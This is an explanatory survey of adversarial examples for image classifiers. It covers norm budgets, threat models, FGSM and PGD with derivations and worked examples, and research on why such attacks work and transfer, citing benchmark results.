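# Adversarial examples under norm-bounded perturbations: attacks, defences and what the evaluations show

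## Norm-bounded adversarial examples and how robustness is scored

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard illustration is a photograph that a neural network labels correctly until an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013 but have not eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks remain far less robust than human vision.

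Studying adversarial examples precisely requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Most of the literature measures the change with a norm, a mathematical measure of size, and allows any change whose size is at most a fixed limit, written ε. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack.

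### Images, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention of scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so many perturbation budgets are written as fractions with denominator 255.

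A classifier turns this list into one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and a function named softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_i$. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the correct class $y$, and is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$. For example, if a three-class model gives logits of 3, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, $p_y$ is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.35. If an attacker alters the image so that the logits become 2, 2.5 and 0, $p_y$ falls to 0.36, the loss rises to 1.02, and the prediction changes to the second class.

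The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Attacks don't use the gradient of accuracy because a small change to one pixel value almost never changes the predicted label, so there is no slope to follow. The loss does have a slope, but it is only a proxy for misclassification, and an attack can raise it a good deal without changing the predicted label.

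### Measuring the size of a change

δ denotes the list of changes, one per value. Four measures of its size are common. The right-hand column gives each measure for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, when every value changes by 8/255.

| Measure | What it measures | Size in this case |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | about 96 |
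| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | about 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | about 0.031 |

(Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, so their ℓ0 figure here would be 1,024.)

A budget can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to eight steps each. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by about 2.3 steps, or change only one value by half the brightness range. The set of all inputs within the budget of a given image is called its norm ball, although for ℓ∞ the shape is a cube.

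Most experiments use three image datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 values), and the customary ℓ∞ budget is 0.3. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 3,072 values per image. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and robustness research generally uses its 1,000-class subset, often at a resolution that gives 150,528 values per image. The reference budgets for CIFAR-10 (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2) and ImageNet (4/255 in ℓ∞) come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced.

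These budgets are meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. How small that is depends on the images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of ℓ∞ size 0.3, whereas noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a solid grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess.

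Robustness scores depend heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) attacked a normally trained 18-layer network that had 95.09% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 57.86% at a budget of 1/255, 8.94% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. For this reason, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), like most work that compares defences, uses the same budget for every model.

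### Threat models

The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, no experiment could refute the claim that a defence works.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, but some attackers need them. For example, someone trying to unlock another person's phone must make the face recogniser identify them as the phone's owner.

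A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands weaker attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

"Black-box" covers several different situations. An attacker who cannot query the target can train a separate model on similar data, craft adversarial examples against it, and hope that they also fool the target, which is called a transfer attack. If queries are possible, the attacker can use the answers to train a closer copy, called a substitute, or can search for an adversarial example directly by trial and error, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) sets out. Papernot, McDaniel and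 Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used substitutes to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% with 800 queries each.

Those figures do not generalise to every task. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports eleven black-box attacks on eight models that classify marks on ballots, and the transfer attacks were mostly ineffective. The strongest attack on five of the eight models was Square Attack, a random search that needs the model's numerical scores as well as its final answer. So a claim that a model resists "black-box attacks" means little unless we know what the attacker could observe.

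### The discoveries of 2013

People were evading classifiers long before deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples* that spammers added characters to their emails to get past filters, and that Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between adversary and classifier in 2004. Two papers from 2013 gave the subject its present form.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), showed how to attack any classifier whose score has a usable gradient. Their procedure takes a small step in the direction that makes the input look less malicious, and whenever the accumulated change exceeds the permitted distance, it moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. Then it repeats. As a demonstration they attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with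 a flat boundary, and made it take a handwritten "3" for a "7". The limit was an ℓ1 budget of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. (*Wild Patterns* (2017), a later history, describes these digits as attacks on nonlinear learners, but the classifier in the 2013 experiment was linear.)

Their more practical test used malicious PDF files. The detector counted keywords in each file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content could break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

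Neural networks seemed much safer in the same test because the search stalled. Their scores were almost flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the malicious file towards the typical features of legitimate ones, the search moved again and evaded the same networks more often.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and brought the problem to deep image classifiers. Where Biggio and colleagues fixed a distance and looked for the most damaging change within it, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

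$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \text{ and } x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $l$ the chosen wrong label and $r$ the change. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, classify a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches, using changes that averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

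Szegedy and colleagues also found that random noise is much less effective than a deliberate search. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size. Adversarial examples also transferred between models, though less readily than the paper's summary suggests. Examples made for a network trained on one half of MNIST caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

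*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. The flaw is therefore not peculiar to deep networks, although some readers thought it was.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big]$$

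where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Making no change is always permitted, so $R$ cannot exceed clean accuracy.

$R$ is hard to compute because it depends on every permitted image. Even if the attacker can change each value of a CIFAR-10 image only in whole steps, up to eight in either direction, the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing $R$ exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

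Researchers estimate robustness by running an attack. If the attack finds a misclassified image inside the norm ball, the original image does not count as robust. If it finds nothing, either no such image exists or the attack missed it. The measured score counts the original image as robust in both cases, so it is an upper bound on the true value. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound.

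Hou and Liu tested an ordinary network and one they had trained on attacked images, both with perturbations bounded by 8/255. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps; and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the field commonly uses as a minimum test.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
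|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.09% | 21.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Training on attacked images | 84.07% | 52.39% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

Each row describes one unchanged model. Testing with FGSM alone would have put the ordinary network's robust accuracy at 21%, when it was actually zero. The other network's true robust accuracy is at most 31.29%, and a better attack could lower that bound further.

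Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose creators reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running one of its four component attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

The slack also varies between models, which can change their ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists eleven ImageNet classifiers whose AutoAttack scores were 2.3 to 6 percentage points below their PGD scores at 4/255. One of these models led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. With 1,000 test images, the AutoAttack gap is seven images, which is close to a tie.

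### Whether the permitted set is the right one

A robust accuracy figure can mislead because the attack may have missed the worst point in the permitted set, or because the set itself may have been badly chosen. Better attacks and more computing time make a missed point less likely, but they don't correct a badly chosen set. Neither does a proof, because it covers only the changes that its threat model allows.

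A norm can be a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every value changes by the maximum amount, far outside any budget in use, but a person sees the same stripes. The same budget can also allow different amounts of change at different resolutions. Changing every value by 4/255 in a 150,528-value ImageNet image gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. That is three and a half times the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, although the ℓ∞ budget is half as large.

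*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also criticises the standard CIFAR-10 setting. It argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, and that results on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. The argument about resolution seems stronger than the one about detection, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum.

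Defenders of norm balls mostly concede that the rule is artificial. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that a model that resists such changes may still fail against realistic attackers, but a model that cannot resist them will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. This inference is sound when the real attacker can make every change in the ball. But an attacker modifying a malicious PDF can add keywords and cannot safely remove them, so a detector that fails somewhere in an ℓ1 ball around the file may fail only at points this attacker cannot reach.

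## The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack required solving an optimisation problem for each image, which made it too slow for routine use in training. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient per image. They proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions, and took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for this.

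### Deriving the step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

FGSM treats this approximation as if it held across the whole norm ball. The attacker's problem is then to make the sum as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. Each term contains only one $\delta_i$, and the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ either way. The full perturbation and the predicted rise in the loss are therefore

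$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, however small the gradient, because the ℓ∞ bound limits each value separately. In practice the attacker also clips the result so that it remains a valid image.

An ℓ2 budget is shared between all the values, so the attacker should spend more of it where the slope is steep. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that maximum when δ points along the gradient. The best step is $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, and the predicted rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Under ℓ1, the whole budget goes on the single value with the steepest slope. One rule covers all three cases:

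$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Mathematicians call the $q$-norm the dual of the $p$-norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a two-class linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 weights, each either +0.05 or −0.05. It computes a single logit $z = w \cdot x + b$ and gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If that probability is 95%, the logit is 2.94.

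With ε = 8/255, FGSM lowers each value's contribution to the logit by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. Over 3,072 values, this lowers the logit by 4.82 to −1.87, and the classifier's confidence in the correct class drops from 95% to 13%.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the noise has the same size as the FGSM perturbation in every norm, but most of its effects on the logit cancel out. The logit moves by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.05 \times 8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.09, so the confidence usually stays within half a percentage point of 95%. FGSM's shift is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times that standard deviation. This cancellation helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than a deliberate search.

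FGSM is exact for a linear binary classifier, because the logit is linear in the input and the loss always rises as the correct logit falls. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

### Results on networks

The attack also worked on models for which it is only an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, and on maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

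| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales. The MNIST values ran from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It is not equivalent to 25.5/255 and is not directly comparable with the modern budget of 8/255.

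FGSM takes so little compute that "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" could also use it during training. The paper trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and generated new examples as the network changed. The error rate on MNIST FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size barely helped. A network trained with each value randomly moved up or down by ε still had an error rate of 86.2%.

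The 17.9% figure understates the newly trained network's worst-case error rate, even on the paper's own evidence. FGSM examples made for the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the new one, slightly higher than the 17.9% caused by examples made for the new network itself. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so the worst-case error rate was at least 19.6%. Later work found that one-step training can leave networks open to attacks that take several steps. The network also remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it got wrong.

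### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the worked example above also applies to deep networks, because designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the network's logits were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are rare pockets between correctly classified points.

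They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. FGSM still produced an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. This fits the linear account, although RBF networks of this kind also generalise poorly. There was less support for the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which would average out over many networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member.

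The linear account does not fully explain the success of stronger attacks. If the loss were linear throughout the norm ball, no perturbation inside the ball could raise it more than FGSM does. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hou and Liu tested kept 21% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step. The loss must therefore be nonlinear enough within a budget of 8/255 for the extra steps to strengthen the attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

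The damage FGSM can do to a linear classifier depends on how large the sum of its absolute weights is compared with its margin on real images. Adding pixels doesn't necessarily increase that sum. If we split every pixel into four identical ones, the classifier needs weights only a quarter as large to produce the same logit, so the sum stays the same. High dimension therefore doesn't fully explain why FGSM works. Linearity explains how thousands of small changes accumulate, but not why training gives a network weights that are so easy to exploit.

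### Features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that those weights are useful. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, even if a person couldn't see it. Some of these patterns are faint enough for a small perturbation to reverse.

They formalise this for two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

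$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$. A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful but fails the second condition. For a linear feature with weights $w$ and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst change lowers the correlation by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same quantity as in the derivation of FGSM. A feature with small weights on thousands of pixels can therefore predict the label well on ordinary images and still indicate the wrong class under attack. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains how the attacker reverses the feature and the other explains why the network relied on it.

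The main evidence is a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50.
2. For each training image they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to that class.
3. They gave the altered image the target class as its new label. A slightly altered picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so to a person the training set looks mislabelled.
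4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless, it should have learned nothing useful. With a larger perturbation budget, accuracy reached 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

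One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of the target class that a person could also recognise. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. They also ran a version in which every image received the label of the next class in a fixed order, which makes leakage a less plausible explanation. The visible content of the training images was now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing on the real test set. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on that set.

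They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by a network they had trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on that set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At the same budget, robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training, which uses attacked images. Changing the data therefore produced less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

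### Direct tests since 2019

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated the findings in the journal *Distill*. One reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, described adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say their own experiments do not rule out other causes.

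In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Following Nakkiran, they then changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while several separately trained copies of it still gave the correct answer. Training on these examples gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. So perturbations can fool one network without containing anything useful for training another.

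Crawford and colleagues call these cases "adversarial bugs". After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of them went back to the correct label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

To estimate how often an ordinary PGD attack finds bugs, they compared the average output of four copies of the network before and after each successful attack. The table gives the share of successful attacks that moved this average by less than a tenth of its usual difference between unaltered images of the two classes.

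| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also clearly affected the copies, as the features account predicts. More than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network did not. These shares describe the examples that PGD tends to find, which may differ from the examples that exist. For instance, the modified attack could still make bugs for an ordinary network at 16/255, with a success rate of 98.1%. The measure also assumes that anything the copies share comes from the data, but some of it could come from their identical architecture.

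The relabelling result extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five sets of medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over classes, so that common classes do not dominate.)

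These features are much less useful when the images change. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. After Mouton and colleagues applied blurring, noise, compression and similar corruptions, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. The order reversed in this way on every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered test images, some of which robust networks classify correctly. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features help only networks trained on labelled examples. "Useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense therefore means useful for a particular task on a particular distribution of images.

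### Why adversarial examples transfer

According to the linear account, attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports a linear component in transfer, but 54.3% is also high for a model that is supposed to be highly nonlinear, since there are nine possible wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. Both models' mistakes may instead cluster on a few digits, which would produce agreement even without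 similar weights.

According to the features account, networks share vulnerabilities because they learn the same faint patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target version of their relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but Crawford and colleagues also found support for this account when a new network learned almost nothing from perturbations designed not to transfer.

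*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of an image can transfer between classifiers, but perturbations of a network's internal activations do not. Two networks can compute the same function using different internal representations. Any image that fools one will then fool the other, but the same change to their activations need not have the same effect in both.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD examples transferred well between adversarially trained classifiers, even ones with different architectures, but poorly between ordinary classifiers or from one group to the other. If all ordinary networks learned the same non-robust features, the examples should have transferred well between them. The result fits better with a weaker version of the account, in which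 each network learns its own subset of a large set of such features.

### Explanations from inside the network

Neither account describes how a network's internal representation makes it vulnerable. One proposal starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can make small changes to many features that add up to a large change in the one that matters. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real ImageNet network, they could show only that robust training lowered an indirect measure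 of superposition, because nobody can directly control superposition in such a network.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best ℓ2 attack on a small linear network and found that PGD's perturbations closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence for superposition in particular, because the best attack on a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows anyway. Their transfer result is more informative. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as separately trained synthetic models came to arrange their features more similarly.

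Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many dimensions are filled by the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class fill roughly 10 to 20. A region with that many dimensions passes close to nearly every image, so a small step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, but even the most robust had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and robust training could reduce the dimension as a side effect of whatever makes the network robust.

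## Iterative attacks and projected gradient descent

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole norm ball, but the loss often curves well before the edge. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

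The clipping brings every value back to within ε of the original and into the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0-to-255 scale with α = 1, so each step changed every value by one brightness level. For ε = 8 they took ten steps, two more than needed to reach the edge of the ball from the original image.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the accuracy even at a budget of 2, but did little further damage until the budget passed 32. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48.

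The difference is much larger for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner let both attacks use whatever budget they needed to make Inception v3 predict a randomly chosen class. FGSM succeeded on 2% of images and the iterative attack on 99%. However, Yuan and colleagues note that FGSM's perturbations survived better than iterative ones when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed the images.

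### The algorithm

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a function under constraints. (Raising the loss counts as descent because it is the same as lowering the negative of the loss.) They started the search from a random point in the norm ball instead of the original image, and repeated it from many such points to explore more of the ball.

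For an image $x$ with label $y$, a budget ε and a step size α, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from the norm ball. For ℓ∞, this means drawing each $\delta_i$ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
4. If δ has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.
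5. Clip $x + \delta$ so that it remains a valid image.
6. Return to line 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the steps run out.
7. If the run fails, return to line 1 and draw a new start. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

The norm determines lines 3 and 4:

| Norm | Step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | limit each $\delta_i$ to the range from −ε to ε |
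| ℓ2 | $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$ | if $\|\delta\|_2 > \varepsilon$, multiply δ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ |

The ℓ∞ projection adjusts each value of δ separately, while the ℓ2 projection shrinks them all in proportion. For example, if a step takes δ to a length of 0.625 and the budget is 0.5, the ℓ2 projection shrinks every value by a fifth. Because the original image is valid, the clipping in line 5 only moves values back towards it, so it can't push δ out of the ball.

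The attacker still has to choose the step size α and the number of steps, although newer attacks set the step size automatically. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so each pixel value could move by at most 0.4. The ball is 0.6 wide, so a value that started near one edge could not reach the other.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels. The attacker can change them by $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is

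$$L(a,b) = a + b - 3ab$$

The gradient is $(1-3b,\ 1-3a)$. At the original image the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 2 there, but the true loss is −1, so the attack has helped the classifier.

Starting from the original image with sign steps of 0.25, PGD first reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.3125. Both entries of the gradient are still positive, so it moves on to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both entries are negative. PGD then returns to (0.25, 0.25) and alternates between these two points forever. Because $a$ and $b$ start equal and always have equal gradients, the search cannot leave the diagonal. Smaller steps would bring it close to (1/3, 1/3), which has the highest loss on the diagonal, 1/3, but the loss there rises if $a$ and $b$ move apart.

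A start at (0.1, −0.2) breaks the symmetry:

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.45 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

The projection shortens the last three steps, which would otherwise leave the permitted square. The highest possible loss is 3, which the attacker can also reach at (−1, 1). With uniformly random starts, about 12% of runs get stuck in a two-point cycle and the rest reach one of these corners. If the attacker tries three random starts, the chance that all three fail is less than 0.2%.

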